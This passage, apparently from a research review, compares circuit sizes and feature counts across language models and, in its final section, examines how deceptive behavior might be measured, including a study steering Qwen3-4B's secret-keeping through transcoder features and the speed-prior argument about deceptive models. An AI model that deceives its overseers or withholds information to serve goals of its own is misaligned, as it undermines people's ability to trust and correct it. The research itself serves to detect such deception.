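The feature pool shrinks gradually. At 85 percent faithfulness, the edge count hardly changes, except that one model needs more edges than the standard one. At 95 percent, the edge count falls sharply with the weakest adversarial training and then stays the same with stronger training, although the pool shrinks by another 300 features. The models rank in a similar order on both counts only at 90 percent, so one could guess from two models' pool sizes which has fewer edges at that threshold, but not at 85 percent.

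The coarse set of circuit sizes may hide some agreement, since circuits of 1,100 and 1,900 edges would both appear as 2,000. The feature pool also covers only four token positions at one layer, while the edge count covers the whole network. A model could therefore represent names with fewer features at that layer and still pass the names through as many heads as before.

Feature and edge counts can also rank two behaviors the same way within a model, even when they disagree about how two models compare on one behavior. In the standard model, indirect object identification has a larger feature pool than Greater-Than (1,612 compared with 563) and needs more edges at 85 percent (1,000 compared with 128). The order is the same in the robust model. This is weak evidence that the counts measure the same thing, because Elimadi counted features at different token positions for the two tasks.

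In Zhang's image classifier, the number of weights in the circuits fell by a factor of three or more, while their number of nodes rose by about 4 to 6 percent. The grokking study counted only neurons, so it can't show whether the number of edges or weights would have fallen too.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined whether the order of models by circuit size stays the same when researchers change how they find the circuits. They trained transformers with between 0 and 90 percent of their weights at zero to predict the next step in short logic proofs. Each model learned from a full curriculum, only proofs that use a single rule, or only proofs that combine several rules. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

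For each kind of circuit, the three starting points ranked in the same order by circuit size when the researchers repeated the search or changed how they divided attention heads into nodes. The share of nodes in the most compact kind of circuit changed by only about one percentage point between searches. But for circuits chosen to keep loss within a limit, the order changed when the limit rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

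The most successful models had the smallest compact circuits, as a share of all nodes. They solved 73 to 77 percent of the proofs on average, while the others solved at most 33 percent. So a model that does a task better doesn't necessarily use more of the network. This doesn't show that one model solves the same proofs with fewer parts, because the models weren't equally good.

Circuits of equal size can also consist of different parts. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most-used attention heads in a dense model's circuits with those in the circuits of a model that had 75 percent of its weights at zero. The average overlap was about 0.67 on proofs that both models solved. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken the ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

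### Deceptive and honest behavior

According to the speed-prior argument, a deceptive model should use more of its network than an honest model that behaves equally well in training. None of the studies described so far tested this by comparing circuit sizes or feature counts for deceptive and honest behavior, either in one model or in two matched models.

The closest study is Lim, Leow and Chia's *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which looked for features involved in deception in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Its 100 prompts instruct the model to keep a secret word hidden, and a user then asks for the word. The researchers called an answer deceptive if the model withheld the word and non-deceptive if it revealed it.

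They built attribution graphs from transcoder features and followed the connections by hand from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the output. They kept the 112 features for which raising or lowering the activation changed whether the model revealed the word. The ten most common each appeared in 55 to 95 percent of the prompts.

Lowering those ten features made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had withheld it. Raising them made it withhold the word on 21 percent of the prompts where it had revealed it. As a control, the researchers changed 100 random groups of ten features drawn from the other 102. The ten most common features had a significantly larger effect than these groups, both when lowered and when raised.

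Lowering just two features, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, made the model reveal the word on all the prompts where it had withheld it. Lowering other pairs from the top ten, as controls, did so on 45.8 percent of those prompts on average, so the controls also had a strong effect. Raising the features was less reliable. Raising the top ten also made the model reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had withheld it, which suggests that such large changes sometimes disrupt the answer instead of making it more deceptive.

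These results are evidence that some features influence whether Qwen3-4B keeps a secret, but they don't show how much of the network the behavior uses. The count of 112 depends on which features the researchers noticed and tested, and they made no corresponding list for honest answers to compare it with. Keeping a secret because the instructions require it also doesn't involve the reasoning described in the speed-prior argument, in which a model behaves well in training to serve a goal of its own.

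Even with a count for both kinds of answer, this task would make a poor comparison. The model has to copy a random string of letters and digits to reveal the word, but it can withhold the word with a standard refusal. A larger circuit for honesty might only show that copying takes more edges than refusing. A useful control would be a prompt with no secret word, which the model could honestly refuse by saying that it doesn't know the word. The difference in circuit size between the two refusals would depend less on what the model writes.

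A comparison between two models would need a different control. Researchers would have to compare a model trained to deceive with one given the same amount of training on honest examples. If they used the original model instead, the extra training itself might change the circuit size, as it did in Zhang's image classifier. Both models would also have to give the same answers on the prompts used for counting, since the prediction concerns models that look alike in training.

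Gao and colleagues suggest studying deception in more detail by training a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow set of tasks. Small learned networks translate each model's activations into the other's, so a change to one node in the sparse model becomes a change in the dense one. In a test on quotation marks, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of mark made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on deception.
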